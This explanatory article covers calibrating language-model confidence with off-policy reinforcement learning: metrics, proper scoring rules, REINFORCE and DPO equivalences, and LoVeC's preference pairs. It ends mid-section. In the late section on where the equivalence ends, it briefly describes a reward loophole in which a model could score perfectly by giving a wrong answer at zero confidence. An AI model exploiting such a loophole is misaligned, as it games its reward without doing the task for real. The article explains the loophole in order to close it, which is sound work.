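# Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Uncertainty in Language Models

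## What calibrated uncertainty means, and what makes training data off-policy

A language model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Developers can train a model towards this with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs with a reward and updates the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For calibration, the reward compares the stated confidence with whether the answer was correct. Training data is on-policy if the answers are sampled from the current model, and off-policy if they were recorded from an earlier copy of the model, another model or a person. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that users can pass a calibrated model's least confident answers to an expert and accept the rest.

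One trivia question will do for most of the definitions. Suppose a model, asked ten times for the capital of Australia, answers Canberra seven times and Sydney three times. (A model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same question can draw different answers.)

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

The model's accuracy on this question is 0.7, whatever confidence it states. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if, among answers with stated confidence p, the probability of being correct is p, for every value of p. The model meets this condition if it reports 0.7 with each of its ten answers. A much less accurate model that answers Canberra only twice in ten tries also meets it if it reports 0.2 each time.

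A calibrated report can also be useless. If ten answers are all marked 0.7, a reader can't tell which ones are correct. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simulation with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty and ten answers to each. One estimator always returned 0.5, the overall accuracy. Its calibration error was 0.00, but it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

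A model can therefore rank right answers above wrong ones, which the literature calls discrimination, without being calibrated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared seven sources of confidence on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several paragraphs. The probability the model gave to the words of its own answer discriminated best, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.36, which is very poor calibration.

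Confidence can also refer to either the model's chance of answering a question correctly or the chance that a particular answer is correct. Before the model answers the Australian question, its confidence should be 0.7, its chance of answering correctly. Once it has written "Sydney", its confidence should be the chance that Sydney is correct, which a model with any relevant knowledge should put well below 0.7. Finlay and colleagues train the first kind of confidence to match the success rate over a group of attempts, and the second to match the correctness of the one answer. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied the first kind in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and assign a probability to each. After an audit removed 13,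 the model attempted the other 87. Its advance probabilities distinguished the problems it solved from those it didn't with an AUROC (explained below) of 0.714. AUROC measures only how well the probabilities rank the problems, so this result doesn't show whether the model solved 80% of the problems it marked 80%.

### Where the confidence comes from

Verbalized confidence is confidence the model writes out as text, such as "Canberra. Confidence: 0.7". The main alternative is token-probability confidence. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and this method uses the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, which Damani and colleagues average. The method is weak when a model reasons before answering, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it. After a paragraph of reasoning that concludes in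 favour of Sydney, the token "Sydney" gets a probability near 1, however shaky the reasoning was.

A third option is to sample several answers and count how often each appears. Tian and colleagues did this because they could not see token probabilities for the closed models they tested. They drew ten answers per question and used the frequencies as the model's probabilities, which for the Australian question would give 0.7 for Canberra. On the trivia set TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's sampled probabilities had a calibration error of 0.140, and asking the model to state its confidence as a number along with the answer cut this to 0.068. On science questions, however, Claude 1 did worse when asked this way than when sampled. None of these 2023 models had been trained to state confidence.

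Verbalized confidence suits reinforcement learning because the confidence number is part of the model's output, so the reward can depend on it just as it depends on the answer.

### The metrics, by hand

Take the ten answers and suppose first that the model reports 0.7 on each.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. Each Canberra answer scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each Sydney answer scores 0.7² = 0.49, so the average is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

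Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here there is one bin with mean confidence 0.7 and accuracy 0.7, so ECE is 0.

AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes it as the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Seven correct answers of "Canberra" and three wrong answers of "Sydney" make 21 pairs. All ten answers have the same confidence, so every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.5.

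Now suppose the model reports 0.9 on six of the seven Canberra answers, and 0.4 on the seventh, which it reached by hesitant reasoning, and on all three Sydney answers. The 0.9 bin has accuracy 1, a gap of 0.1, and the 0.4 bin has accuracy 0.25, a gap of 0.15. ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. The Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.09. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 18 of the 21 pairs and ties in the other 3, so with ties counted as half, AUROC is 19.5 / 21, or 0.93. The last row of the table shows the same order with inflated confidences.

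| Reports on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on all ten | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on six Canberras; 0.4 on the other four answers | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 on the same six; 0.85 on the other four | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.93 |

The uninformative report has a better ECE but a much worse Brier score, because the Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. The inflation does not affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences and so is unchanged by any rescaling that preserves that order (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 2026).

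These metrics have limitations that affect nearly every result in this field. ECE is noisy in small samples. If the 0.4 bin holds only four answers, exactly 40% of them cannot be correct, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap there. ECE also depends on the binning. Damani and colleagues use ten bins, while *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* uses a smoothed version with none, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. Accuracy also affects the metrics. A model that is right nine times in ten and always reports 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.09, the same as the second row above, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows both theoretically and empirically that differences in accuracy confound comparisons between models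 by ECE or Brier score. The same concern applies to comparisons between training methods when one raises accuracy and another does not.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the reported probability equals the true one, so its negative can serve as a reward. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as the constant report shows. The other common proper rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Reporting 0.95 on Sydney gives a penalty of 0.90 under the Brier score and 3.0 under the log score. Reporting 1.0 raises those penalties to 1 and infinity, respectively.

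### Policies, rewards and the common training methods

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, which gives each possible output a probability. For a prompt x and an output y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability π(y | x) is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy, so the ten answers about Australia are ten rollouts. A reward is the number assigned to a rollout.

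In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker supplies the reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes it, the policy samples a group of rollouts for one question, and the checker scores them. Each rollout's reward minus the group mean, which serves as the baseline, is divided by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that rollout's probability. If seven rollouts answer Canberra and three answer Sydney, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so the result is about +0.65 for each Canberra rollout and −1.53 for each Sydney rollout. The calculation does not use stated confidence, and Damani and colleagues find that ordinary RLVR harms calibration.

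Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given target text. It does this for every target, right or wrong, so practitioners usually filter out wrong answers first. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of a better and a worse output for the same prompt. It widens the gap between their log-probabilities, measured relative to a frozen reference copy of the model. For a better output y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the loss is −log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]), where π and π_ref give an output's probability under the trained model and the reference, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how far the model may move from the reference. DPO needs no sampling during training.

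### On-policy, off-policy, offline

The behaviour policy is whatever produced the training data. Training is on-policy when the behaviour policy is the current version of the model, and off-policy otherwise. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to the timing of updates. A rollout sampled in round k of training is on-policy if the update in round k uses it, and off-policy if a later round reuses it, because the model has changed by then.

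The standard correction for the difference between the current policy and the behaviour policy is the importance weight, which is the current policy's probability of an output divided by the behaviour policy's. Suppose that, when asked for Australia's capital, last week's copy of the model answered Canberra half the time and Sydney half the time, and today's copy answers them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Each recorded Canberra then gets a weight of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each recorded Sydney gets 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Averaging correctness over last week's answers with these weights gives 0.5 × 1.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0 = 0.7, which is today's accuracy, without new samples.

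"Offline" is a narrower term than "off-policy". *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses "off-policy" as the umbrella term for learning from data that some other policy collected, and notes that off-policy algorithms often keep collecting data as they learn. A typical one stores rollouts from all its past versions in a replay buffer and adds to it every round. Offline training uses a dataset that is collected once and never extended. A run that mixes last week's answers with newly generated ones is therefore off-policy but not offline.

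The boundary between on-policy and off-policy data is less clear in practice. GRPO and its ancestor PPO often take several update steps on one batch of rollouts, so the data is slightly stale from the second step onward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) still classes both as on-policy, on the grounds that the importance weights correct only a small drift within one iteration. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) note in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that training is rarely truly on-policy, since large systems often generate rollouts in parallel with the updates. It seems sensible to keep calling data on-policy when it lags by only a few steps, because it is still very different from a dataset that another model wrote.

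### Three parts of a training example

These definitions treat an output as one object, which is too coarse for calibration. A training example contains a prompt (or, in a longer task, the prefix so far), an answer, and a confidence report, and each can come from the current model or from elsewhere.

| Case | Prompt | Answer | Confidence report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers to old exam questions | elsewhere | current model | current model |
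| Another model's answers, fresh confidence | elsewhere | elsewhere | current model |
| The model's own answers and reports from last week | elsewhere | older copy | older copy |
| Fixed text with a fixed confidence | elsewhere | elsewhere | elsewhere |

A policy assigns probabilities to outputs given a prompt, so data can be on-policy even if the prompts came from elsewhere. For example, if the model being trained generates new answers to old exam questions, those answers are on-policy.

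When the current model rates its confidence in another model's answers, the data is partly on-policy and partly off-policy. The recorded answer in effect becomes part of the prompt, and the current model generates the confidence report itself, so the report can count as on-policy for the reward. But the model is learning to judge answers it might never have produced. If the other model wrongly answers Melbourne, the current model learns how confident to be in Melbourne, even though it does not make that mistake itself.

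The model's own answers from last week are off-policy, even though the model's name is the same. How much this matters depends on what the confidence is about. The correctness label on an individual answer stays valid, because "Sydney" is wrong no matter which model wrote it or when, but a success rate can become outdated. If last week's copy found Canberra five times in ten and the current model finds it seven times in ten, a model trained on the old records to predict its own chances before answering would learn to report 0.5 instead of 0.7. Finlay and colleagues describe the group success rate as an estimate of the current policy's chances, not of the question's intrinsic difficulty.

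When the training data pairs fixed text with a fixed confidence, both the answer and the reported confidence are off-policy. The training is also offline if the dataset never grows. The simplest example is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a file of answers with confidence scores.

Prompt and answer are harder to separate in longer tasks, because the prefix contains the agent's earlier actions. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains a model to predict at each step of a text game or shopping task whether the whole attempt will succeed. In the offline arm, the prefixes come from recorded episodes of the untrained model, and the current model generates a new action and confidence. The label is the outcome of the recorded episode, even if the current model chose a different action. Neither "on-policy" nor "off-policy" describes this setup well, so it is better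 to list where each part of the data comes from.

### How loosely the terms travel

Researchers disagree about what counts as on-policy or off-policy, most visibly with DPO. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, train models to attach a confidence score to every sentence of a long answer, and call their DPO method off-policy. The sentences come from the model before this training, with preferred scores from a fact-checking model and rejected scores drawn at random. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, also run DPO on a fixed set of outputs sampled from the model before training, but call that data on-policy. They reserve "off-policy" for responses from a different model. *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering* (2026), a field guide to training robot policies, likewise calls data on-policy if the starting policy collected it. By contrast, *Trinity-RFT* (2025), which describes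 a training framework, classes SFT and DPO as off-policy, along with variants that train on the model's own samples. The survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Model Post-Training*, counts replayed outputs from earlier policies as off-policy, in line with the definition above.

By that definition, DPO on a model's own earlier outputs is both off-policy and offline. The data matches the model at the first update, but training then moves the model further from the data with each update.

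*CroCo*, a study of multilingual tuning that does not measure calibration, reports that its gains require on-policy data. It bases this on a comparison of recorded outputs from the model itself with recorded outputs from another model. When it also tried sampling during training, it found no improvement over the fixed set. A reader who takes "on-policy" strictly could draw the opposite lesson, that training should use fresh samples throughout.

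## The objective: scoring a confidence report against a recorded outcome

The simplest off-policy setup for calibration starts from a file of questions, recorded answers and correctness labels. The current model reads each question with its recorded answer and reports how confident it is that the answer is correct. Write x for the question, a for the answer, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The answer comes from a behaviour policy μ, and the report c, a number between 0 and 1, comes from the current model π_θ, where θ stands for the model's parameters. A scoring function S turns the report and the outcome into a reward. Training looks for the parameters that maximize the expected reward:

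J(θ) = E[S(c, Y)], with x from the file, a from μ(· | x), and c from π_θ(· | x, a).

Only the report depends on θ. The answers in the file and their correctness are fixed, so training can raise the reward only by changing the model's reports. Whether that leads to calibration depends on the scoring rule S.

### Why the true probability earns the most

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026), a study of event forecasting, calls a score strictly proper if reporting the true probabilities scores better on average than any other report. The Brier reward, 1 − (c − Y)², is strictly proper.

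Suppose the answer is correct with probability p. Split the error c − Y into (c − p) + (p − Y) and square it, which gives (c − p)² + 2(c − p)(p − Y) + (p − Y)². Since Y averages p, the middle term averages zero. The last term averages p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. Therefore

E[1 − (c − Y)²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

The report appears only in (c − p)², which is zero at c = p and positive everywhere else. For p = 0.7 the rewards are:

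| Report c | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The reward for a correct answer is highest at a reported confidence of 1, and the reward for a wrong answer is highest at 0. The slope of the reward with respect to the reported confidence c is 2(1 − c) for a correct answer and −2c for a wrong one. With seven correct answers and three wrong ones, the slopes at c = 0.7 sum to 7 × 0.6 − 3 × 1.4 = 0, so the total reward is highest at the true frequency, even though no record contains that frequency. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 lowers the average reward by only 0.01, while the reward for a report of 0.7 varies by 0.4 depending on whether the answer was right. Correcting a small miscalibration therefore takes many records.

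A penalty that grows with the error does not always make honest reporting optimal. If the reward is 1 − |c − Y|, its expected value is pc + (1 − p)(1 − c), which is linear in c. At p = 0.7, the honest report of 0.7 has an expected reward of 0.58, while a report of 1 has an expected reward of 0.70, so training on this reward would produce overconfidence.

The Brier reward can also be derived from the decisions that people make with a confidence report. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a user who wants an answer only if its chance of being right is at least t. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and abstaining scores 2t − 1, so answering beats abstaining exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t. If the model reports confidence c, it answers at every threshold up to c and abstains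 at higher ones. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally, is 2cY − c², which equals Y − (c − Y)². Y is fixed for a recorded answer, so this score differs from the Brier reward by an amount that doesn't depend on the report.

Before they took this average, Wu and colleagues put a randomly drawn threshold in each prompt and rewarded the model for answering or abstaining accordingly. The model's refusals barely changed with the threshold. The averaged reward worked better, but it also had the model report a number instead of deciding whether to answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

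### Brier score or log score

The log score, which is log c for a correct answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, is also strictly proper. Its expected slope is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is zero only at c = p. The two scores therefore have the same optimum, but their gradients differ in size when c is far from p.

Suppose the confidence is a token probability, which the model computes by mapping an unbounded number, the logit, to the range from 0 to 1. If the model gives 0.99 to a wrong answer, training on either score lowers the logit, but the gradients differ in size. The log score's gradient with respect to the logit is 0.99, while the Brier score's is 2 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02, because the mapping is nearly flat there. The log score therefore corrects this confident error about fifty times as strongly. It applies the same strong correction when the answer is right but the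 label marks it wrong, and recorded labels often come from imperfect checkers.

*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) adds the log and quadratic scores when training a model that picks from a fixed list of options. It uses the log score because it gives strong gradients on confident mistakes, and the quadratic score because it is bounded, which keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) also trains on the sum, and *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) uses a weighted average. Any such mixture is still strictly proper, because both scores have their highest expected value at the same report.

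The log score can give infinite penalties, so code has to guard against them. Ye and colleagues point out that putting a floor under the probability makes the score no longer exactly proper. Suppose the floor is 0.01 and the true probability is 0.995. A report of 0.995 has an expected score of −0.028, but a report of 1 does better, at −0.023, because the floor caps the penalty for the rare miss. With this floor, claiming certainty improves the expected score only when the true probability is above about 0.973 or below about 0.027.

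### What the true probability depends on

The proof takes p as given. In training, p is the share of correct answers among the records that the model can't tell apart, even though "Sydney" is always wrong and so in one sense has probability 0 of being correct. If the model can't distinguish the Canberra records from the Sydney records, its best strategy is to report 0.7 on all ten, for an average reward of 0.79. If it can, reporting 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney raises the average to 1. A model may therefore meet the calibration condition long before it has learned all it could from the file.

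Ye and colleagues formalize this for forecasting. Their agent searches a news archive limited to articles available by a given date, reads some of them, and reports a probability for each possible outcome of an event whose outcome is now known. The same outcome can be used to score reports made on several dates, so 1,028 training events yield 3,965 forecasting tasks. The best report on each date depends on what the agent has read by then. Ye and colleagues divide the shortfall in expected score into an information gap, caused by failing to find evidence in the archive, and a reporting gap, caused by misjudging the evidence the agent did find.

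Suppose an agent forecasts a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, and the articles it has read fit two situations equally well. The full archive would support a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. The agent's best report from its evidence is 0.7, which is off by 0.2 in each situation, so the information gap adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected loss. Reporting 0.8 would add a reporting gap of (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01. Optimizing a proper score closes the reporting gap when the evidence is fixed, but the agent has to search better to close the information gap. We can't tell from a rise in the total reward which gap has shrunk.

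### One outcome scores every possible report

In most off-policy problems, the record contains only the outcome of the action taken. Antunes and colleagues give the example of a legal office that routes court communications to its units. Sending a letter to one unit reveals whether that unit was right, but not which unit would have been right if it was not. To estimate a new routing system's accuracy from the old system's log, an analyst needs importance weights. If the old system never sent letters to a particular unit, weighting cannot recover how well that unit would have done.

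A confidence report is also an action, but its reward doesn't have this problem. Once the file shows that the recorded answer "Sydney" was wrong, anyone can work out that a report of 0.9 earns 0.19, a report of 0.5 earns 0.75 and a report of 0.1 earns 0.99. It doesn't matter what the behaviour policy reported at the time, or whether it reported anything. The report therefore needs no importance weight. (The answer may still need one if the aim is good average calibration on the current model's own answers, which can differ from the recorded ones.)

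This full information depends on the assumption that stating a confidence does not change whether the answer is correct. The assumption holds for a trivia answer that is already on file and for nearly all forecasts of public events. But it fails for an agent whose low confidence triggers a retry or hands the task to a person, because the report then affects what happens next, and the log does not contain the outcome that a different report would have led to.

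If the report must be one of a limited set of numbers, the expectation over reports is a short sum. For one record it is

Σᵢ π_θ(cᵢ | x, a) S(cᵢ, Y),

where the cᵢ are the allowed confidence levels. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train on this sum with the squared error as the score. Their prompt leads the model to write its answer followed by "Confidence:" and a number. At the position of the number, they read the model's logits for the tokens from 0 to 100, or from 0 to 9 in a coarser version, and convert these into probabilities that add up to 1. They multiply each probability by the squared error that its level would incur, add up the products, and differentiate the total directly.

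For example, suppose the model reads the incorrect recorded answer "Sydney" and gives 60% probability to reporting 0.9 and 40% to reporting 0.5. Its loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. The gradient shifts probability from 0.9 to 0.5, and neither report has to be sampled. Li and colleagues apply this loss to answers that the model being trained wrote, but the formula would be the same for answers from any source.

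### Numerals and token probabilities have different optima

When the model reports confidence by writing a number, the best policy is to write the same number every time. Averaged over outcomes, the squared-error loss is p(1 − p) + Σᵢ qᵢ(cᵢ − p)², where qᵢ is the probability of writing level cᵢ. The sum is a weighted average of squared distances from p, so the loss is lowest when all the probability is on the level nearest p, as Li and colleagues prove. If p = 0.7, the optimal policy always writes 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. On the ten-level scale, where digits stand for ninths, it always writes 6, meaning 0.67.

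If an answer is correct 70% of the time, a model that writes 60 half the time and 80 half the time reports 0.7 on average, but its expected penalty is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 70. Training should therefore push the probability of the token "70" toward 1, so that probability doesn't measure the model's confidence in the answer.

The report can instead be a token probability. Suppose we ask the model whether the recorded answer is correct, and q is the probability it gives to "yes". The loss (q − Y)² is then a quadratic function of q rather than a weighted average of fixed losses, and its expected value is lowest at q = p. A model that is 70% confident splits its probability 70/30 between "yes" and "no". Gan and colleagues train their model this way, with one probability for each option on a fixed list and no generated text. Token probabilities avoid the rounding that numerals impose,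 but a user who sees only one sampled "yes" can't tell whether q was 0.55 or 0.99.

Both results describe an optimum that training may not reach. With the same loss, Li and colleagues cut the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA, the question set they trained on. The ECE of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell only from 0.63 to 0.42.

### When REINFORCE follows the Brier gradient

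REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, samples an output, computes its reward, and moves the parameters along the gradient of the output's log-probability multiplied by that reward. For written numerals, the expected update is Σᵢ π_θ(cᵢ) S(cᵢ, Y) ∇log π_θ(cᵢ). Because π∇log π = ∇π, this equals the gradient of the sum above, Σᵢ π_θ(cᵢ) S(cᵢ, Y). REINFORCE therefore uses sampling to estimate the gradient that Li and colleagues compute exactly.

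For token probabilities the result is less obvious, because the method samples an option while the quantity to be scored is that option's probability. Antunes and colleagues give the derivation, and they credit the observation to Anthony Maio, the developer of an open decision model called eve-rlcd. Let q_k be the model's probability for option k, and let y_k be 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The model samples an option and receives the reward y_k − q_k, that is, correctness minus the stated probability. The expected update is

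Σ_k q_k (y_k − q_k) ∇log q_k = Σ_k (y_k − q_k) ∇q_k = −½ ∇ Σ_k (q_k − y_k)².

This is half the negative gradient of the Brier score summed over all options. With two options, that sum is 2(q − Y)², so the update follows the full negative gradient of the one-term Brier score, (q − Y)², used elsewhere in this section.

Suppose the model gives Canberra, the correct answer, a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3. Sampling Canberra gives a reward of 0.3, and sampling Sydney gives −0.3. The REINFORCE update to Canberra's logit is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for a Canberra sample and −0.3 × −0.7 = 0.21 for a Sydney sample, so the average update is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.126. Differentiating (q − 1)² directly gives a downhill step of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3, which is also 0.126. The direct loss gives this value every time, while REINFORCE gives 0.09 or 0.21 depending on the sample.

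The reward must include the stated probability. If the reward is 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, the expected update maximizes the chance of sampling a correct option. When Canberra is correct in 70% of indistinguishable cases, the model maximizes that chance by giving Canberra a probability of 1. Antunes and colleagues therefore expect a plain correctness reward to cause overconfidence.

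The code must also treat the reward as a fixed number, even though it contains q. If it differentiates through the reward as well, it maximizes a different objective, the expected value of y_k − q_k. With two options and a true probability p, that objective peaks at (2p + 1)/4, so a model trained this way would report 0.6 where the true probability is 0.7.

When the correct option is already recorded, sampling adds noise but no information. Antunes and colleagues therefore train on the scoring rules directly and reserve reinforcement learning for cases like the routed letters, where only the chosen action's outcome is observed. The same reasoning applies to a recorded answer with a correctness label. Asking the model for the probability that the answer is correct, and rewarding it with a proper score, is a yes-or-no classification problem. One could call this off-policy reinforcement learning,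 but its expected updates are the same as those of a supervised Brier loss, up to a constant factor.

Some reinforcement learning systems already contain such a classifier. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the policy's reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a critic that minimizes squared error is fitting a probability of success with the Brier score. Wu and colleagues used the critic's prediction at the last token of an answer as a confidence estimate and found it a strong baseline.

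*this-that-model-1.0* gives another way to estimate a Brier gradient from samples, for data that record an action in an unpredictable environment and the one outcome that followed. It draws several options from the model and compares them with the outcome. The estimate is twice the share of draws that match the outcome, minus the share of pairs of draws that match each other. Suppose the model gives Canberra 0.7 and Sydney 0.3, and four draws produce three Canberras and one Sydney. If Canberra is correct, the estimate is 2 × 0.75 − 3/6 = 1.0. The exact value is 2 × 0.7 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.82, and the estimate averages to this over repeated draws. Subtracting the share of matching pairs discourages the model from putting all its probability on one option.

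Ye and colleagues show that subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, shrinks the expected policy-gradient update by a factor of 1 − 1/G for a group of G samples but doesn't change its direction. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, however, can train the model toward confidences that differ from the true probabilities.

*From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) analyses a related method in Laya, another open decision model. Laya adds random noise to the logits and scores the resulting distribution. If it did not also subtract the mean and rescale, the expected update would follow the gradient of a slightly blurred version of the score, and the blur would disappear as the noise shrinks. The paper also compares sampled and direct objectives on the same data, which tests whether the equivalence matters in practice.

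TypeSafe's decision model, Jev, prompted several of these open versions, but the company has not published the details of its "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions." The founder's launch announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), gives only the method's name and aim. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that TypeSafe has disclosed using strictly proper scoring rules.

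### Where the equivalence ends

The exact sum becomes impractical when the model reasons in free text before it reports, because the probability of a report is then a sum over every piece of reasoning that could have led to it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible fifty-token arguments, so training has to sample. The obstacle is computation rather than missing information, since the recorded outcome can still score whatever report a sampled argument leads to. For example, the model can read the recorded answer "Sydney", write several new arguments about it, and receive a reward for the confidence it reports after each one. The reasoning and the reports are then on-policy, even though the answer is off-policy.

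When the model writes out its reasoning before reporting a confidence level, the expected score for each sampled piece of reasoning can still be computed exactly by summing over the confidence levels. Only the reasoning needs REINFORCE. If training reuses reasoning from an older copy of the model, importance weights become relevant again, because the current model might assign that reasoning a quite different probability.

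Ye and colleagues' forecasting method falls into this category. The event's outcome is on record, but the agent searches and reasons afresh in every rollout, and a supervised loss on the final probability alone would not teach it what to search for. Their best variant lowered the Brier score, summed over all possible outcomes, from the untrained model's 0.731 to 0.626 on held-out events. This shows that training on recorded outcomes can work with sampled reasoning, but not that it beats a supervised alternative.

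The equivalence also ends when training changes the answer. A new answer needs a new correctness label, since the file has labels only for the answers it contains. The Brier reward also stops being a sensible objective on its own. Strict propriety makes honesty the best report for a given answer, but the best-scoring answer may still be a bad one. An honest report earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is 0 or 1. A model that answers "Canberra" with an honest 0.7 averages 0.79, and it could earn a perfect 1 by answering "Melbourne" with a confidence of 0. With recorded answers the model can't do this, because it doesn't choose the answer.

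Damani and colleagues close this loophole by adding a point for correctness, which gives the same reward, Y − (c − Y)², that Wu and colleagues derived from thresholds. An honest report then earns p² on average, so an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward. Damani and colleagues show that this isn't true when the point is added to the log score, because over some range an answer with a lower chance of being correct has a higher expected reward. With natural logarithms and equal weights, a certainly wrong answer reported at confidence 0 earns 0, while an honestly reported answer earns less than 0 on average unless its chance of being correct is above about 0.65. The log score doesn't have this problem on recorded answers, where the choice between the two scores affects only how the model learns to report.

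## Preference pairs: the same answer with a better and a worse confidence score

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can train a model's confidence using only a fixed dataset. Each record pairs two copies of the same answer, one with a better confidence score and one with a worse score, and training raises the probability of the better version relative to the worse. Neither the answers nor the confidence scores need to come from the current model, whereas a scoring-rule reward is applied to confidence scores that the current model generates.

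### How LoVeC builds its pairs

Zhang and colleagues use this method for paragraph-long answers in which every sentence carries its own confidence score from 0 to 10. Their training questions come from WildHallu, a set of 7,919 people, things and concepts that users had asked chatbots about. They build each pair in four steps:

1. The untrained model writes a paragraph about the subject, without confidence scores.
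2. GPT-4o reads the paragraph alongside web search results and rates each sentence from 0 (completely incorrect) to 10 (completely correct).
3. The winning output is the paragraph with GPT-4o's ratings as the confidence scores.
4. The losing output is the same paragraph with a random wrong score after each sentence, drawn from the other ten numbers.

Suppose the model writes "Australia's capital is Canberra. The city was founded in 1788." The second sentence is false, so GPT-4o might rate the two sentences 10 and 0. The winner then has the confidence scores 10 and 0, and the loser might have 4 and 7.

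The untrained model often fails to follow this format, so Zhang and colleagues first run SFT on the winning outputs for one epoch (one pass through the data). They then run DPO for one epoch, with the SFT model as the frozen reference.

### What each term of the loss does

The DPO loss introduced earlier is −log σ(m), where the margin m is β times how much more the winner's log-probability has risen than the loser's since the SFT stage. The function σ turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, which acts as the model's probability that the winner is the better output. The loss is 0.69 at the start, when the margin is zero, and falls towards zero as the margin grows. The gradient also shrinks, so pairs that the model already separates well have little further effect. With a smaller β, the output probabilities have to move further from the reference to produce the same margin.

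If the answer is a single sentence, its probability is the same in both outputs and cancels in the difference, leaving only the probabilities of the two scores. In a longer paragraph, the shared text does not cancel completely, because each later sentence follows different scores in the two versions and may be more likely after one than the other.

SFT on the winning outputs has no such cancellation. The sentences average about 20 words and each has only one confidence number, so most of the SFT loss is computed on text that the model wrote itself.

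### SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same model

After the SFT stage, Zhang and colleagues compared training Llama-3-8B-Instruct for another epoch of SFT, an epoch of DPO, or an epoch of on-policy GRPO. During GRPO, the model generates new paragraphs with confidence scores, and the reward is based on the log score of each confidence against a rating of the sentence.

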